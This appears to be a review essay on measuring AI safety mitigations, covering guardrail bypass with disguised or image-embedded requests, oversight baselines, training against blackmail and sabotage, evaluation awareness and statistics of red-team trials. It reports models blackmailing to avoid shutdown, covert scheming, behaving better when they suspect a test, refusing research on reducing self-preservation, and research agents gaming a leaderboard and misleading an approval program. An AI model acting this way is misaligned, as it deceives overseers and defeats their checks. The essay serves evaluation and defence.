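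The baseline should also have the same computing budget as the mitigation. Zhao and colleagues' guardrail processed about 6.3 times as much text per office task as the unguarded agent. A fairer baseline would be an agent with the same budget, which it could use to review its own plans.

### Whose refusals are they?

When a chatbot with a guardrail refuses a request, either the guardrail blocked it or the model behind the guardrail declined it. Researchers usually report the total, and readers tend to credit the guardrail with all of it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately from the same set of responses. Their guardrail answers a blocked request with a fixed message and never passes it to the model, so no request can count twice. They counted exact copies of that message as the guardrail's refusals, then used an AI grader to find the model's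 own refusals among the other responses. The guardrail's share is its refusals divided by total refusals.

The same guardrail ran in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests per test. There were three settings, and in two of them the attacker had disguised the request.

| What the guardrail received | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
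| None of the request, which was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The condition in the last row can't occur in real use, because a guardrail that could read the original request would already have defeated the disguise. But testers can create it by accident, because some test software stores the original request and passes it to every part of the defence. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test systems and a widely used set of attacks, and found several places where this could easily happen. They did not find any published result that this mistake had inflated.

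A guardrail's share of refusals does not measure how much harm it prevents. In one test, the guardrail blocked 28 of the 100 disguised requests and produced 45% of the refusals. Yet successful attacks fell only from 57 without the guardrail to 48 with it, and the change was not statistically significant. Most of the requests it blocked would probably have failed anyway. Across the four tests with disguised requests, the guardrail prevented 9 to 20 successful attacks per 100, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. When it received the original, undisguised requests, it appeared to prevent 38 to 59 per 100.

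A test can fail to show whether a guardrail works if the model behind it already refuses most harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues put such requests in images and compared a guardrail that reads only text with one that also reads images. On a model that refuses most of these requests by itself, 91 of 100 responses counted as refusals with the text-only guardrail and all 100 did with the image-reading one, so the two looked almost equally good. But the text-only guardrail produced none of its 91 refusals, while the image-reading one produced 99 of its 100. On a model that usually answers these requests, the image-reading guardrail cut the attack success rate from 60% to 2%, while two text-only guardrails left it at 59% and 61%.

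The measured benefit changed most for a different defence, ECSO, which has the model check its own answer and write a safer one if necessary. ECSO does this only when the user attaches an image, so Zhang and colleagues attached an irrelevant one. When ECSO received the original request, it cut successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 63 points, from 68% to 5%. When it received only what the attacker had sent, the reduction was 3 points and no longer significant. They had run the two tests on different days, and when they repeated them together, the smaller reduction was 11 points, still not significant.

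Further tests on two open models suggest why. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the original request would help ECSO recognise harm, but it made no significant difference at that stage. It mattered when ECSO rewrote the answer, because the model was then replying to a plain harmful request, which it tends to refuse, instead of the attack. Even without the original request, ECSO still cut attack success rates by 15–27 percentage points in three of seven combinations of model and attack. Another defence, SemanticSmooth, cut one attack's success rate from 57% to 2% whichever text it received. These figures come from 100 requests per test and mostly small or older models, so they won't carry over to other systems.

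### What each layer adds

Developers often stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards see the same attacks and let through shares p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The share of attacks that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If each lets through 20% and their failures are unrelated, 4% get past both. With a correlation of 0.6, 13.6% do.

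*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured what seven safeguards add on Vicuna-7B, an old model with weak safety training. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% with the strongest one, a separate model that classifies requests and answers. A safeguard that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt reduced the rate to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. With all seven, the rate was 2%, a difference from 3% too small for the test to detect.

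A developer who compares all seven safeguards with the undefended model can report that the rate of safety failures fell from 74% to 2%. But the strongest safeguard alone gave almost as much protection, and adding the other six raised the share of harmless requests the model failed to answer from 26% to 83%. The undefended model failed to answer 8%. The seven together also refused 23 of the 100 harmless requests that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse, so adding up separate tests would have understated the number of mistaken refusals.

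Testing the safeguards separately also overstated how well they protect together. Without the strongest safeguard, the other six together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Combining their individual results had predicted that only 47% would get through. None of the four pairs that the researchers attacked directly did better than its stronger member.

A layer that seems redundant in one test may still help against other attackers. A second type of attack, with one-thirtieth of the search budget, got past the strongest safeguard 19% of the time. Testers can check what each layer adds by removing one at a time from the full stack and repeating each type of attack. Testing a layer only by itself can overstate its contribution, because the other layers may stop the same attacks.

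Researchers who combine several defences also need to check that each one still works alongside the others. *The Price of Safety* (2026) measured four defences that protect an agent's stored memory from false information, using the same model, questions and grader for each. In the first attempt to combine all four, one could no longer reach the memory and failed on every question. Without an error message, this could have been mistaken for a real result, but the program crashed, so the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it before the runs they reported.

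### Oversight compared with trusting the model

Some mitigations rely on people to check an AI system's work. Researchers in "scalable oversight" look for procedures that would let people supervise systems that know more than they do. To be useful, a procedure has to work better than the easiest alternative, which is to accept whatever answer the system gives.

Scoring higher than both the person alone and the model alone isn't enough to show that a mitigation works. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives them a score of 65%. A model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 30% + 70% × 75% = 82.5%. They beat the model without catching any of its mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer, and this advantage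 disappears once the model knows everything they know.

In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), a study led by Modulo Research, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suspect that this strategy contributed to an influential 2022 result, in which people talking with a model outperformed both people and models working alone. They reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people were right less often after longer exchanges. That fits their explanation, but people may also talk for longer about harder questions. They found no such pattern on a second task, about long stories that nobody had time to read, where the strategy would not have helped.

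In the first of the paper's own two experiments, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking with GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right and the people got 69%, which was significantly worse. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers and learned that they were usually but not always correct. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received guiding questions written by GPT-4. The group with guiding questions got 73% right and the group without them got 74% (p = 0.19). Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research,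 even when those answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses that the guidance would help, and found no significant support for any of them. In a secondary analysis, the guided group improved slightly less than the other group, but only among the first of two waves of participants. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and experts thought that just 39% of the research questions it suggested for those 12 would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The models are old and the participants were not specialists. Recchia and colleagues rightly conclude that their null results show little about stronger procedures, such as a debate between two models.

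Recchia and colleagues point out that in several earlier tests, the model had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so someone who always trusted it would score only 50%. A real system gives the answer it considers best, which makes always trusting it a much harder baseline to beat. When they wrote, they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight procedure had beaten a leading model that chose its own answers.

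### Publishing results before and after mitigation

A finished model may give little dangerous help because its safeguards are good or because it knows very little. The difference matters because weak safeguards around a model that knows little could fail when its successor knows more. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should test and report on models both before and after adding mitigations, since either result can mislead without the other. The "before" result shows how much dangerous help an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. The "after" result shows whether the safeguards stop ordinary attempts.

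*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed leading companies' reports and found that few included test results from both before and after mitigations were applied. It illustrates the problem with four models, all since replaced. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, would have looked equally risky on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge alone, since both got 70–75% of the questions right. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15%.

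This example is weaker than the argument it illustrates because Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models before mitigation. They instead measured knowledge with questions mild enough for the finished models to answer, so they compared two properties of finished models rather than the same model before and after mitigation. They also sorted the models into safer and riskier using thresholds they describe as arbitrary.

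Developers who publish results from before and after mitigation should explain what "before" means. Anthropic, for example, tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without clearly defining the term, according to Bowen and colleagues. If such a version has had some safety training, the comparison understates the effect of the mitigations. Publishing full results could show attackers which models are most worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give the detailed results to approved government bodies and tell the public at least whether a model has crossed set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

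### Comparing a mitigation with perfect safety

Developers can make a mitigation look better than it is by comparing it with a system so poorly protected that nobody would release it, and critics can make it look worse by comparing it with a system that never fails. For example, a critic could truthfully report that attackers had beaten the strongest safeguard on Vicuna-7B, but leave out that the safeguard had cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%.

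The right baseline is whatever the developer would otherwise do. If the developer would release the model unprotected, the baseline for that attack is 74%. If the developer would use another filter that lets through 5% at the same cost and with no more mistaken refusals, the safeguard's advantage is 2 points. If the developer would keep the model private, outsiders could not use it to do harm, and the critic is right to compare the safeguard with zero. Even then, some attackers might get the same help from another company's model, so withholding this one would prevent only the harm that depends on it.

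## Testing mitigations that train the model to behave

Some mitigations have no attacker to stop. Developers also train models not to deceive, blackmail or sabotage of their own accord, and they test the training by putting the model in staged situations where it could do these things. The score on such a test can improve while the model's behaviour elsewhere stays the same. This can happen in three ways:

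- The training cases resemble the test cases, and the model learns to behave well only in situations like those.
- The model recognises the test and behaves better because of it.
- The developers try many versions of the training and keep the one with the best score, which was partly luck.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers can't use a test to distinguish a model that has overfitted to the test's peculiarities from one that deliberately behaves well during tests. They need evidence from outside the test to tell the two apart.

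### Training cases that resemble the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its own and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

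Kutasov and colleagues began with about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a temptation similar to those in the test. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses under extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and deleted those instructions before training. This reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, so a developer who had looked only at the test would have overstated the mitigation's success. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can stop a test from detecting a problem without removing the problem.

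Other kinds of training generalized better. In one data set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this data improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did better on the audit. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

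It is less clear that the other training carried over less well because it resembled the test. Claude had also rewritten every advice response to fit the constitution, and without that step, training on the advice data left the misbehaviour rate at 19%. The advice training may have carried over better partly because its responses were better. Among released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on the test-like cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This is consistent with the resemblance being the cause, though the two models differ in many other ways.

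A model can also learn about a test by training on text that describes it. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, but newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which training on documents about the design of evaluations made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned that they were in a test.

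### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training cut o3's covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%, and that some of this training also at least doubled the evaluation awareness seen in the model's written reasoning.

Training can improve a model's test score just by making the model suspect tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 15% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 3% when it does, and that it suspects a test 20% of the time. Its overall rate is 12.6%. If training makes it suspect a test 60% of the time and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 7.8%. With real users, whom it doesn't suspect of testing it, the model would still misbehave in 15% of cases.

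To find out whether awareness of being tested affected o3's behaviour, the researchers edited its reasoning. When they removed passages showing this awareness, covert behaviour increased. When they inserted such passages from other transcripts into reasoning that had shown no suspicion, covert behaviour decreased. This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

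Stated awareness is still unlikely to explain most of the fall in covert actions. Even if three-quarters of the trained model's transcripts had mentioned a test, and every remaining covert action had occurred in the other quarter, the rate in that quarter would have been 1.6%. Those transcripts might come from scenarios that were less likely to produce covert actions even before training, but the gap between 1.6% and 13.0% is large.

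The model may also recognise tests without saying so, which is harder to rule out. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a coding model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in settings that looked like tests. They then removed every detected mention of testing from its reasoning. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in the test-like settings, and a smaller model did so 65 percentage points more often. Measuring the effect of awareness by editing the visible reasoning may therefore underestimate it.

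Evaluation awareness can also rise for reasons unrelated to the mitigation. According to Hobbhahn, it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of another OpenAI model, during training meant to improve capabilities. In the anti-scheming study, awareness increased even though the researchers had removed training examples that mentioned evaluation.

The evidence from other models is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which stated awareness of being tested had little effect on the behaviour of open models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply with harmful requests more readily if it thinks nothing real is at stake. Developers therefore can't assume that recognising the test made no difference to a good score, but the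 mere possibility of recognition isn't enough for a critic to dismiss it.

Measuring whether a model is aware of being tested has the same problems as measuring harm. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations fairly well using the internal activity of six open models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The grader's instructions also affected the measured rate. For trained versions of the Olmo 3 models, a grader using a scale of 0 to 3 found some sign of awareness in about 3–6% of responses. With a scale of 0 to 100, it gave 57–67% a score above zero. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model believed the scenario. When the rate is high, results can be so hard to interpret that one outside evaluator declined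 to give a verdict on a model's alignment.

### Keeping the best of many variants

Suppose developers train 20 variants of a model, but the training has no effect and every variant still misbehaves in 30% of cases. They test each variant on 100 randomly drawn cases, so the standard deviation of each measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will, on average, be nearly 1.9 standard deviations below the true rate. The winning variant will therefore seem to misbehave in only 21% or 22% of cases. This improvement of 8 or 9 points is due entirely to luck, and on new cases the variant would misbehave 30% of the time on average.

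With 150 variants, the false improvement would be about 12 points. With 20 variants and 1,000 cases each, it would be just under 3. Using the same cases for every variant also reduces the false improvement, because every variant then gets the same mix of easy and hard cases. Critics can make the opposite mistake by trying 20 scenarios and publishing the one in which the trained model did worst.

AI agents make this problem more pressing because they can try so many variants. In a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures:

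- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, applied them to a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and saw the scores on a shared leaderboard. The score for each method came from three to five benchmarks (standard test sets). For each benchmark, a program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

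gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. The program then combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n values and takes the nth root. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero. This stops a method from winning by doing well on only some of the benchmarks.

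The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark entirely hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and plays the other characters while a judge scores the tested model's behaviour. Nobody had used the Petri results to choose a method, so luck in the earlier selection could not inflate them.

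The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The chosen methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all the Petri audits, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence of real improvement on small models. The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The agents' best method outscored the best idea from 28 experienced researchers on every failure the researchers had worked on. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

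Using several benchmarks proved essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had never seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

The top leaderboard scores may also have meant little more than middling ones. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, with lower audit scores being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The winners' leaderboard gains over the middle methods could have been partly luck or specific to the benchmarks, but four audited methods per failure are too few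 to tell.

A separate AI monitor reviewed the agents' work and flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agents had run the same model again, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, the agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to mislead the program that approved proposals. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The monitor may have missed other cases, and because it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, it may share blind spots with the agents it was checking.

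Honest selection can favor shortcuts too. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring version got 48 points, compared with 21.6 for the best version that passed every check. Chen and colleagues rejected the higher scorer because it refused too many harmless requests, the reason for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. Their checks on general ability in the main experiment were looser. All ten reported models got worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but they still passed because the tests were too small to establish a drop of that size.

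### Removing one feature of a scenario at a time

A held-out test can show that training failed to carry over, but it may not show why. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios in which testers can change one feature and keep the others. They asked four models, all since replaced, to act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage the work. Each scenario combined four features:

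- the aim of the research
- the task, such as writing training data
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers read a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms. The models refused to help at different rates, and changing one feature of the scenarios at a time helped explain why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused research with aims such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. Telling them that the research would change a different model made no overall difference to refusals, but replacing the aim with an ordinary one, such as improving mathematics, reduced them substantially. The original scenarios alone would have left open the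 explanation that the models were protecting themselves from modification.

Changing only one feature can be difficult when an AI model plays the user. The model running these scenarios had instructions to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes made a harmless task sound worrying. For example, it turned a project on mathematics into one on teaching models to solve homework problems rather than help students learn. Souly and colleagues therefore added scenarios without those instructions. Refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for Opus 4.5.

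Developers can test a mitigation the same way, by running every version of the scenario on the model before and after training and checking whether the improvement holds in each one. Even a small detail can matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so a test that used only the name Claude would have made the model look safer.

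Souly and colleagues also separated two reasons a model might suspect a test: an unrealistic environment and an unusual task. They took tasks from their colleagues' real coding sessions and ran them in the simulated environment. The models could barely distinguish the simulations from the real sessions. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that awareness depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is. Adding convincing emails and file names may therefore do little to reduce suspicion if the task itself looks like a test.

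When it reasoned before answering, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But when Souly and colleagues asked the models to identify tests, Opus 4.5 did at least as well as Sonnet 4.5. A developer who had counted only spontaneous mentions could have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.5 was less aware of being tested. Hobbhahn worries that efforts to reduce evaluation awareness may only make it less visible.

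### Held-out tests, varied realism and limited looks

People outside the development team should write the final test. A developer who writes both the training data and the test may build the same assumptions into each, even without copying any cases. In Landy and colleagues' study, 15 teams tested the same hypotheses in very different ways, so a second team's test is likely to cover situations that the developer didn't consider. The outside team should keep its test private until the developers have finished training, and replace it after publication because future models may be trained on text about it.

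Test designers also have to decide how different the test should be from the training. In Chen and colleagues' study, the hidden test for power seeking used new games from a collection the agents were already optimising for, while the one for prompt injection used a different kind of task. Success on the prompt-injection test is therefore better evidence that the training carries over to new situations. But if a test is very different from the training, a mitigation may fail it in situations the developer never claimed to cover, so the developer should state beforehand which situations the claim includes.

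Both the original and the trained model should be tested at several levels of realism, from obvious exercises to tasks taken from real use. If the improvement shrinks as the scenarios become more realistic, the model may be responding to signs of a test. Testers should also vary the format, since Heidari and colleagues cite a study of 37 open models in which recognition of tests depended largely on format. They also need to check whether the models find the scenarios realistic. Hobbhahn describes a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series that rejected a scenario about its successor because it was sure the next model would be GPT-5.

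Complete realism isn't always possible or necessary. Souly and colleagues point out that some dangerous tasks would look suspicious even in real use. If the model would also suspect a test in real use, its behaviour in the test may still be a good guide to how it would behave there.

Developers should limit how often they see test scores. They can use one set of cases to improve the training, a second to choose among the best variants, and a third only once, for the final result. If a disappointing result leads them to change the training, they need new cases for the next final test. They should also report how many variants they tried and how many times they looked at each score, counting repeated runs of the same model.

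The limit should apply within a conversation too. Petri can rewind a conversation and try again when the model refuses or mentions a test, so a report based only on the last attempt may leave out the behaviour that caused the rewind. Souly and colleagues measure behaviour in the last attempt, in any attempt, and on average across all attempts.

In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues used Petri to guide training rather than only at the end. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent chose that method using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so part of the score could be due to luck or overfitting to the audit. A new test by another team would show how much of the improvement remains.

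## Setting the pass mark and the number of trials

Neither team that tested the invented filter could say whether it was worth having, partly because neither had decided beforehand what result would be good enough. Suppose the company claims that the filter stops most skilled attackers and rarely bothers ordinary users. Testers can turn this into two inequalities:

- A₅₀ ≤ 10%
- F₁ − F₀ ≤ 0.5 percentage points

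A₅₀ is the chance that a skilled attacker who knows how the filter works gets specific harmful help with a randomly chosen harmful request within 50 attempts. F₁ and F₀ are the shares of ordinary harmless requests that the chatbot refuses with and without the filter. The filter works as claimed only if both inequalities hold.

The pass mark applies to the true rate, which testers can only estimate. If the pass mark is 10%, a filter with a true rate of 12% could easily score 9% by luck, so a measured rate below 10% is not enough. Testers should compare the pass mark with the upper end of a confidence interval, which is roughly the highest true rate that fits the data.

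### What zero successes can show

If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, all 100 would fail about 5% of the time, and 5% is the conventional cut-off for a 95% upper limit. For n clean trials, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which drug-safety specialists use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

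If attacks succeed 3% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 further independent tries will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an upper limit of 1% takes 299 clean trials and an upper limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. A perfect score on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper limit of 0.57%. That is good evidence against a rate of 1%, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% would also get a perfect score 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that current test sets are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

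Testers need more trials if any attack succeeds. For a 1% limit on the attack success rate, they need 299 trials with no successes, 473 with one or 628 with two. Allowing no successes keeps the test short but often fails good filters. A filter with a true attack success rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would fail the 299-trial test about 78% of the time. With 2,000 trials, the testers could allow 12 successes, and the same filter would pass about 79% of the time.

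Testing each prompt only once can also miss failures that would appear on later tries. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 responses for each combination of model, prompt and randomness setting. Even at the least random setting, about 5.5% of responses were safety failures.

### Attempts that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. Adaptive attackers break this assumption because they learn from each refusal. Their 80th attempt may be much more likely to work than their first, or all 100 attempts may fail because the attackers started from the same wrong idea.

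Kaur therefore counts an attacker's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 attempts. An independent repetition has to start over with a different attacker and no shared information. By this standard, Team B's 50 attempts on a request were at most one trial. If the team also used what it learned on one request to attack the next, its 100 requests were not 100 independent trials either.

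Fixed lists of prompts have a milder version of this problem, because prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If each template produces m prompts and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 12 templates, 25 prompts from each and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are worth about 88. A perfect score would then support a limit of about 3.4% rather than 1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

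What counts as one trial can greatly change the upper limit on an error rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked how often a method for evaluating AI systems raised an alarm when there was nothing to find. The method raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below the 20% tolerance set in advance. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions gives 0 false alarms in 54 trials and a limit of 5.4%. But those 54 results include the same components more than once, so the count of 20 is the safer basis for a verdict.

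How much evidence a failed campaign provides also depends on the attacker. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of strong systems, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and even five failures shift them less than one failure does in the first case. This is another reason to test the attackers on a system with a known weakness.

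For the invented filter, the company could recruit 250 skilled attackers who work separately, which is realistic given that Anthropic's public contest drew 339 people. Each attacker gets one randomly chosen request and up to 50 attempts. The company randomly assigns 200 attackers to the filtered chatbot and 50 to the unfiltered one, and people check every success that the automatic grader records. At least 40 of the 50 attackers without the filter must succeed. Otherwise the attackers may be so weak that even a useless filter would seem to stop them.

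If A₅₀ were exactly 10%, there would be about a 3% chance that 12 or fewer of the 200 attackers succeed, and about a 4% chance that 28 or more do. So 12 or fewer successes support the first inequality, 28 or more refute it, and anything from 13 to 27 leaves it undecided. A filter with a true rate of 5% would have about an 80% chance of passing this part of the test.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

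To test the second inequality, the company sends 5,000 ordinary harmless requests to the unfiltered chatbot and another 5,000 to the filtered one. The unfiltered chatbot refuses 2.0% and the filtered one 2.2%. This difference is nowhere near statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.27 percentage points to a rise of 0.67. The data are consistent with no extra refusals and also with an increase above the company's limit, so the company can't conclude from this test that the filter causes no extra refusals.

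This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. The 0.38-point rise in refusals with Anthropic's classifiers was also not significant, but that doesn't show that refusals were unaffected. If Anthropic used the conventional 5% level, the upper end of the 90% interval must have been at least about 0.7 points, so the result would not have met a limit of 0.5.

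An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Researchers first fix a margin, the range of effects they consider negligible. They then test whether the true effect could lie above the margin and whether it could lie below it, using a 5% error rate each time. Rejecting both possibilities is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an example from drug testing, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between their measured results lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

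The company would not mind if the filter reduced refusals, so it needs only the upper half of this test, a variant that Lakens also describes. The filter passes if the top of the 90% interval is below 0.5 points. With 5,000 requests for each version, the top was 0.67, so the result is inconclusive. If the company sent 20,000 requests to each version and got the same percentages, the top would be 0.44 and the filter would pass. With a large enough sample, a rise in refusals can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass.

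Critics who want to show that a mitigation does nothing also need an equivalence test. In one of the guardrail tests by Zhang and colleagues, successful attacks fell from 57 in 100 to 48, which was not a statistically significant drop. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a rough 90% confidence interval from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 21, so the guardrail might do nothing or might prevent a third of the successful attacks. If a guardrail is useless, Lakens's formula implies that a critic would need about 1,700 attacks with it and 1,700 without it to have an 80% chance of showing that it changes the success rate by less than 5 points in either direction.

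### The cost of each mistake

A test can pass a useless mitigation or reject a useful one. Passing a useless filter wastes computing power and blocks harmless requests. It may also lead the company to release a chatbot it would otherwise have kept private. Rejecting a useful filter delays the release or, if the company releases the chatbot anyway, lets through attacks that the filter would have stopped.

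Kaur uses these costs to work out how much evidence a release needs. The company should release the system only if

P(unsafe) × cost of releasing an unsafe system ≤ P(safe) × cost of an unnecessary delay

If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the company has to be about 99% sure that the system is safe before releasing it. Starting from even odds, it would need 915 trials without a harmful result to be 99% sure that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. To distinguish 0.005% from 0.01% with the same confidence, it would need about 92,000. A few hundred trials without harm can therefore justify releasing a system whose failures are merely annoying, but not one whose rare failures could kill people.

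With a fixed number of trials, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. If the company allowed 10 successful attackers out of 200 instead of 12, a filter with a true rate of 10% would pass less than 1% of the time instead of 3%. But a filter with a true rate of 5% would pass only 58% of the time instead of 80%. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the company would have to test more attackers.

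The margin can also be set by weighing the harmful answers a filter prevents against the mistaken refusals it adds. Suppose the chatbot gets a million requests a day, and the filter would prevent 50 harmful answers among them. If the company thinks preventing one harmful answer is worth 100 mistaken refusals, the filter is worth having as long as it adds fewer than 5,000 refusals a day. That is 0.5% of all requests, which gives the limit of 0.5 points. If the harmful answers were rude jokes, and preventing one were worth a single mistaken refusal, the limit would be 0.005 points.

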